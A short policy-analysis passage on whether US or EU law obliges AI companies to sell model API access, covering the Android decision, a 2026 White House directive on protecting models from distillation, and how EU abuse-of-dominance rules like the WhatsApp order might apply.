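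No law or bill cited in these disputes requires an AI company to sell access to its model to anyone who wants it. The closest rule is the Android decision, which covers models on the phone, such as Gemini Nano, but not the larger models on Google's servers. American policy is moving the other way. On 5 June 2026 the White House told government agencies to work with companies on protecting advanced models from distillation.

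European competition law could sometimes apply to a model API. The WhatsApp order rests on the ban on abusing a dominant position, and the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had closed off infrastructure it had built for others and previously opened to them. A company that sold API access for years and then shut out rivals would fit part of that description. But the Commission would first have to show that the company was dominant, which is hard while customers can choose between strong models from several companies.
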